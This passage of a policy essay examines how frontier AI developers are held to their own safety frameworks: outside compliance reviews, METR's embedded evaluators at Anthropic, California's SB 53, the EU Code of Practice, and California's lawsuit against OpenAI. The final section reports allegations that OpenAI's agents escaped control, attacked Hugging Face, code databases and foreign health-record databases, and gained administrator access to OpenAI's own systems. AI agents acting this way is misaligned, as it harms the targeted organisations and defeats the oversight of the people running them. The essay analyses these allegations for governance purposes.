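### What frontier AI shares with these industries

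In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care, says the more successful programmes tend to face pressure from governments or campaigners, have a clear and impartial check on compliance, and provide somewhere to negotiate new rules. The table adds some features of the two programmes that King's summary does not cover.

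| Condition | Early Responsible Care | INPO | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | About 180 | 26 utilities | About a dozen with published frameworks |
| Who sets the standard | The trade association, but firms chose their own targets | The operators' joint institute | Each developer |
| Who checks compliance | The firm | Staff from the institute and other utilities | Mostly the developer, with some outside reviews |
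| Who compares the firms | Nobody outside the association | The institute, before all the chief executives | Outside groups, mainly from public documents |
| Price of a bad result | Embarrassment | Higher premiums, a grilling by peers, possible closure | Mostly bad publicity |
| Effect of another firm's accident | Shared damage to reputation | Shared damage to reputation, and perhaps a shared bill | Shared damage to reputation, but rivals may gain customers |

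AI developers share some of the conditions that made INPO possible. There are few of them, they have plenty of money, and they employ people who could competently inspect a competitor's work. They would also suffer for one another's mistakes. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry stopped expanding for three decades, and governments might react to an AI catastrophe by restricting every developer.

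But AI developers compete much harder than the utilities did. Government regulation reduced competition between nuclear operators, so they had little reason to fear that an engineer on loan from another utility would help it take their customers. An engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would see secrets that Anthropic spends heavily to protect. The Deepwater Horizon commission expected the same problem among oil companies, whose technology is more varied and secret than that of nuclear plants. It added that oil companies would need assurances that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims. AI companies would want such assurances too, particularly if they agreed to punish a member by making it delay a product.

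Outsiders also lack the kind of data on AI developers that exposed Responsible Care. King and Lenox point out that the chemical industry was among the most closely measured in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is currently one of those industries. Developers publish test results, but they choose the tests, and nobody collects comparable figures from all of them on, say, how often a safeguard failed. King and Lenox think that successful self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". The outside experts who grade AI companies for the Future of Life Institute rely mostly on what the companies disclose, so they are less informed than the developers' own staff.

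The first developers adopted their frameworks voluntarily, although some hoped to influence future regulation. Short and Toffel's evidence suggests that this is mildly encouraging, but that the absence of a regulator monitoring them or their competitors at the time is less so. California's SB 53 has since allowed the state to enforce large developers' frameworks.

Both programmes were industry-wide, which limits what they can teach about AI frameworks. Prakash (2000), in *Responsible Care*, notes that associations, regulators, nonprofits or single firms may each design and enforce a voluntary code, and AI frameworks are the single-firm kind. King and Lenox describe a common code as a potential "smoke screen", since a careless firm can join and look like a careful one. One advantage of single-firm frameworks is that each company has to reveal how much it is willing to promise, and its critics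 can compare the text with a competitor's. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks differ enough for such comparisons to be useful, provided that somebody can also check what the companies do.

When an AI developer writes its own safety framework, no other company has a stake in whether the developer keeps it, which is a disadvantage. Chemical firms that had spent money on Responsible Care had reason to resent members that hadn't, even if they did little about it. If one AI developer weakens its framework, its rivals have no standing to object and may feel free to do the same. A utility executive whose plant is rated 4 has to face 25 others who helped to set the standard, and he can't lower it by himself before the meeting.

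## Outside reviewers, disclosure laws and courts

Unlike nuclear utilities, AI developers have been able to choose their own grades. During 2026 they gave up a little of that choice, partly voluntarily and partly because the law required it. Anthropic and OpenAI brought in outside evaluators, a new California law made large developers answerable for their own frameworks, and the state sued OpenAI in November. Outsiders have mainly gained a share of the grading, while developers still write and revise their rules and are usually the first to interpret them.

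### What a compliance reviewer would check

By May 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks, but outsiders could rarely tell whether a company was following its own. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposed that developers hire independent reviewers to check compliance. The reviewers would leave others to judge whether the framework was strict enough. The paper describes three levels of ambition, and the table gives the lowest and highest.

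| Choice | Minimalist review | Comprehensive review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm with experts in the field |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company intends to govern itself | Also internal reports, staff interviews, code and monitoring systems |
| Test | The framework's text as it stands | A detailed list of controls drawn from the text |
| What the public learns | At most, that a review took place | A summary of the findings |
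| Effect of a failure | No delay | Some actions wait until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company likes | Every 12 months |

The minimalist review would be nearly useless to the public, because a company could fail it, announce only that a review had taken place, and launch its next model on schedule. It might still be a sensible start for a company that had never allowed an outside review.

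A comprehensive reviewer would gain some power over interpretation, because somebody has to turn each clause into a control that can pass or fail. A reviewer writing those controls in 2025 would have had to choose between the two readings of the clause behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, and OpenAI would have found the ambiguity months before a launch depended on what the clause meant.

Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance even before a reviewer finds anything, since research on audits suggests that people do better work when they expect to be audited. Employees may also tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from their managers. The drawbacks include the cost, the risk of leaks, and false confidence if a reviewer passes a company by mistake. By one count, third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020, but third parties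 include every kind of supplier, so this is weak evidence about reviewers. To guard against leaks, a company can log each file that a reviewer opens.

I worry more that, under this design, the company would choose and pay its reviewer, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did. The company could also still revise its framework, so it could respond to a bad review by loosening the rule.

### When Anthropic must call in a reviewer

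Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already promised compliance reviews when the proposal appeared. Anthropic's yearly third-party review checks whether the company has followed its procedures. Anthropic does not promise to publish the findings or name the reviewer, so outsiders might never learn of a failure. Its conflict-of-interest rules cover the people who review its Risk Reports, but the clause on the yearly review has no such rules of its own.

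Reviewers of a Risk Report receive a version with only the redactions Anthropic needs for legal reasons. They publish comments on its evidence and reasoning, and on any claims they dispute. They also say whether the redactions in the public version are justified and whether any of them hide something relevant to a disagreement. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

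Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if the report meets two conditions. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version must omit so much that a reader could not meaningfully assess Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic alone decides whether the first condition is met. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the second is met, so the executives can't prevent a review by disagreeing on that point. The Trust can also request a review when neither condition holds, though that review may be private.

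The first condition became harder to apply in November, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that the company had activated part of its policy. But the duty to commission a review depends on whether a particular model has met the threshold, and one way to meet that threshold is a doubling in the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic's policy does not specify which model is "highly capable" when the evidence is a trend. The company could apply the label to its newest models or argue that the models it has in mind don't exist yet.

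The policy's summary of plans for this threshold says that Anthropic will publish Risk Reports subject to review by at least one "disinterested" outside party, and doesn't mention redactions. The narrower rule probably still prevails, because a footnote says the summary adds nothing to the commitments made elsewhere. Under the policy's timetable, the next Risk Report after August's is due by mid-February 2027. The Responsible Scaling Officer will have to settle the point by then, unless Anthropic amends the text first. On December 2, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the latest.

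A mandatory review would not delay Anthropic's decisions, because reviewers currently assess a decision the company has already made. The chief executive and the officer approve the report, and the plans that follow from it, before it goes to the Board and the Trust. Reviewers get the report within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

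### A review that Anthropic could have vetoed

METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports even though none of these conditions required it. METR published two reviews of the February report, one of the report as it had received it and another that took account of corrections Anthropic was expected to make. It advised readers to rely on the first. This was a good precaution, because readers can't tell how reliable a company's unaided work is if a reviewer's comments appear only after the company has fixed its mistakes.

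METR's next review was more critical. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

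This review assessed adequacy. Anthropic could still have passed a compliance review, since it had promised only to describe the risk. The reviewers' reasoning is also less reassuring than their verdict, because a low risk that depends on the models' limited abilities will rise as the models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any part, but it redacted nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented, but none to its conclusions. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing such harsh criticism to be published. But because a veto can hide a review altogether, readers would not know if Anthropic had ever suppressed one, though nothing suggests that it has.

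### Evaluators inside the company

Those terms were out of date by the time the review appeared. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they could verify the company's safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR had begun work. The other evaluators are SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic was also in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. The company argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that it can show the material to outsiders and let them report their conclusions.

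According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six-member METR team works in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic can require the team to redact some sensitive findings.

In November, the developer used that power to redact most of the key evidence behind METR's estimate that the developer's pace of progress had about doubled. It said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

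Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up AI research might help competitors do the same. Readers could see everything METR wrote in October, when it had seen little evidence. Better access in November let METR see a lot more, but readers could check little of that evidence. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

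Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, had warned against this kind of dependence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that it is too early to talk of auditing, because companies seldom make claims about losing control of AI that are precise enough to verify. She would rather have evaluators work like scientists and publish as much evidence as they can, so that outside researchers can form their own views and tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. She thinks a careful reader of the Hugging Face report can interpret it about as well as she can. Readers of the November report could not interpret it as well as its evaluators could, because of Anthropic's redactions.

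Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design closer to an audit, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and publish the results. This would at least press developers to make testable claims. But a developer that picks the claims can leave out the awkward ones, and Cotra observes that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about loss of control. Apollo itself warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

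OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements for a first phase of embedded assessments by four organisations, including Apollo and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the September 12 pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI says it is honouring the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and Mowshowitz thinks that may be true. OpenAI made this weaker promise within weeks of Altman's stronger one, and it could choose which to measure itself against.

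Embedded evaluators take over some of the grading and may influence how a company interprets its rules by asking awkward questions early. They have no power to write or revise the framework or to stop a launch.

### How independent is METR?

METR is the best-known evaluator at both companies, so its independence is important. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes without qualification that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

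The financial objection is more complicated. METR refuses cash from AI developers for its work, but it accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a lot. It also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic, funded that programme. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the RAND money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

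Gyges also doubts that METR, with about 35 employees, could keep track of a company that employs thousands. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Unlike a bank with its supervisors, Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

Anthropic's standard is looser than an accountant's. The only close personal relationships it rules out are family ties, romances and shared homes, so friendship is allowed. METR's staff could therefore satisfy Anthropic's rules and still fail the test Gyges has in mind.

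METR's published work is the best answer to the charge of bias. METR has written that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, that its monitoring looked weak, and that its models had plausibly crossed a threshold the company said they had not. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to have written this. However, METR agreed each time with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. That conclusion may well have been right, but a friendly reviewer would have reached it too. Cotra's essay, which appeared nine days after Gyges's and doesn't mention it, suggests a better test than asking who knows whom, which is to publish the evidence and let strangers check the evaluator's work. Anthropic's redactions make this test hard to apply.

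Few people understand both frontier models and how tests of them can mislead, and most of those people know one another. A stricter rule on friendships might leave Anthropic with reviewers who are independent but easily fooled. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Only a law, not expertise or candour, could answer the complaint that METR can be dismissed. Amodei (2026) now wants such a law, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines legislation that would include embedded evaluators, testing and auditing, and limits on the speed of AI development. Until something like it passes, the strongest action an evaluator can take is to leave and explain why.

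### How SB 53 makes a company's own text binding

California's SB 53 regulates developers' safety frameworks but does not require embedded evaluators. The law applies to "frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" and have extra duties. A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its models internally. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments under the framework, with the results.

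If the developer then fails to comply with its framework, it breaks the law. Only the state attorney general can sue, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. A court can therefore fine a company for breaking a rule that its own staff wrote.

The law specifies much less about what that sentence must contain. A developer must explain how it approaches thresholds but can choose where to set them. It must also describe its use of outside assessors, though that description might cover very little.

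A developer also keeps control over revisions. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It doesn't need permission or have to give advance notice, so it could apparently loosen a rule, launch a model under the looser version, and explain the change publicly weeks later. Anthropic's own policy is stricter, because the company promises to publish changes by the day they take effect.

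SB 53 is tougher on false statements. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer also may not make one about its compliance with its framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. In the Codex dispute, OpenAI could have used this exception to defend its public claim that it had complied. It could not have used it against the separate charge that it had failed to comply, because that charge doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said.

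The law therefore lets the developer write and revise its safety rules, but gives a court the final decision on interpreting them and grading compliance. A court only gets involved if the attorney general sues, which will usually be after the launch, and until then the developer's own interpretation applies.

### The European code and enforced self-regulation

The law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite described a stronger version of this arrangement in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Under "enforced self-regulation", each firm writes rules to suit its own circumstances, and a public agency approves them or sends them back if they are too weak. The firm's compliance staff enforce the approved rules and must tell the agency if managers overrule them. The agency audits the compliance staff, and breaking an approved rule is an offence.

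The European Union comes closer to this than California does. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025 after consulting companies and others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

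| Question | Enforced self-regulation | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | The firm | The developer, on ten set subjects | The developer, to a detailed specification |
| Who approves them? | A public agency | Nobody | Nobody in advance, but the EU's AI Office receives an unredacted copy and can challenge it |
| Who checks compliance? | The firm's compliance staff, whom the agency audits | The developer, unless the attorney general sues | The developer and the AI Office, often with outside evaluators of the model |
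| Who can revise them? | The firm, with the agency's approval | The developer, which must publish material changes with reasons within 30 days | The developer, which must send the new version to the AI Office |
| What is the maximum fine? | Set by law | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |

SB 53 includes the model's last stage, public punishment for breaking a private rule, but not the approval that is supposed to come first. It protects certain employees who report serious dangers but does not require a compliance officer to report being overruled. The European Code fills some of these gaps. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers and say which they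 would find unacceptable. They must also use independent evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that approving a separate set of rules for every firm would burden an agency, and that firms might write rules that helped them evade the purpose of the law. The burden should be manageable in AI, where only about a dozen companies have frameworks. Evasion is the harder problem, because an agency has to understand a draft well enough to notice what it leaves out. Boeing's regulator struggled to do that, even though it had far more experience with aircraft than anyone has with frontier models.

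### Do penalties make companies promise less?

A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason not to make it, but SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation suggests that this reason should be weak. If a company thinks there is a 20% chance that it will have to break a certain promise, the expected fine for one violation is at most 0.2 × $1 million = $200,000. The promise is then worth making if the goodwill it brings is worth more than $200,000, a trivial sum for a company planning to raise more than $50 billion from investors.

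Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote less specific documents for SB 53 than the ones they had published voluntarily. Their lawyers may have been considering risks other than the fine, such as years of litigation or the disclosure of internal emails. They may also have simply promised no more than necessary, as lawyers usually do. Either way, a large penalty does not seem necessary to make developers write less specific documents.

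California has tried the same design before. Since 2004 it has required commercial websites that collect personal information from Californians to post a privacy policy and comply with it. Most of these policies are now long and general, and reserve broad rights for the company. It is hard to know how much the threat of punishment contributed to this, but the example gives little reason to expect that binding promises will stay precise.

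Legal requirements can also lead companies to promise more. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation, as the European Code requires, but its voluntary framework does not. The Frontier Governance Framework is therefore broader where a regulator set a minimum, but vaguer about safeguards where OpenAI could choose. If that pattern is general, the law should specify more of what a framework must contain. Removing the penalty for breaking promises could bring back detailed ones, but companies would be free to break them.

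Having two frameworks causes another problem. In September 2026, OpenAI was accused of grading its models under its voluntary Preparedness Framework without publishing risk tiers for them under its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI denied the allegation.

SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments made under the legal framework and their results. If a tier is one of those results, the critics have a reasonable case that OpenAI should publish it. Knowing that Astra reached Critical under the voluntary framework isn't enough to work out all its tiers, because the two frameworks define severe harm differently and the voluntary one has no grade for harmful manipulation. OpenAI might argue that the grades are still easy to translate, since its description of Tier 2 in cybersecurity is almost the same as its description of High. But if the public grade comes from one framework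 and the legal duty from the other, nobody outside the company can compare the grade with the duty.

### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the attack on Hugging Face. On the first page of the complaint, the state's Attorney General cited two much older kinds of law. California's unfair-competition law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Public nuisance law lets officials act against conditions that harm a considerable number of people at once, such as a polluted river.

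A broken safety policy fits the first of these in more than one way. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it broke its internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. If the assurances were untrue and customers were likely to believe them, the practice was fraudulent under the law, whatever SB 53 required. An unpublished policy can't have misled anybody, but breaking it could still help the state's case by suggesting that OpenAI knew of a safer way to work and did not use it.

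The nuisance claim is more ambitious because California has to show harm or danger to the public at large, and the direct victim of the attack was one company. The state therefore alleges a pattern in which OpenAI's agents also attacked databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases of health records, and gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems. There is some precedent for using nuisance law against a dangerous product. Several California counties and cities used it against three former makers of lead paint, which agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. The central question in that case was whether the companies had promoted the paint knowing it was dangerous, and California likewise stresses that OpenAI knew its experimental models could behave destructively.

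The number of incidents helps to distinguish a continuing danger from a single accident. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI recently admitted it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages in reply to its subpoenas.

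The figure is hard to interpret without those details. An agent that opens one forbidden web page and a group that breaks into a foreign health database might each count as one loss of control. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, and California presumably counts that attack as a single incident. Until the parties agree on a definition, the 80 incidents could be a grave pattern or mostly minor escapes. Only OpenAI can settle this quickly, and it has chosen not to if California's account of the subpoenas is right.

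OpenAI has called the July attack a "warning shot". It could argue that concentrating its monitoring on the riskiest work was a reasonable judgment that turned out badly. But it would then have to admit that nobody was watching some of the runs, which would be hard to reconcile with any earlier assurance of constant oversight. As of early December, these remain allegations. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before the middle of the month.

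California is asking for civil penalties, an injunction and abatement, which is an order to remove the danger. The injunction and abatement could matter more than the penalties, because a judge could require particular safeguards or monitoring, interpret the order, and punish OpenAI for disobeying it. OpenAI would then have a safety rule that it had not written and could not change without going back to court.
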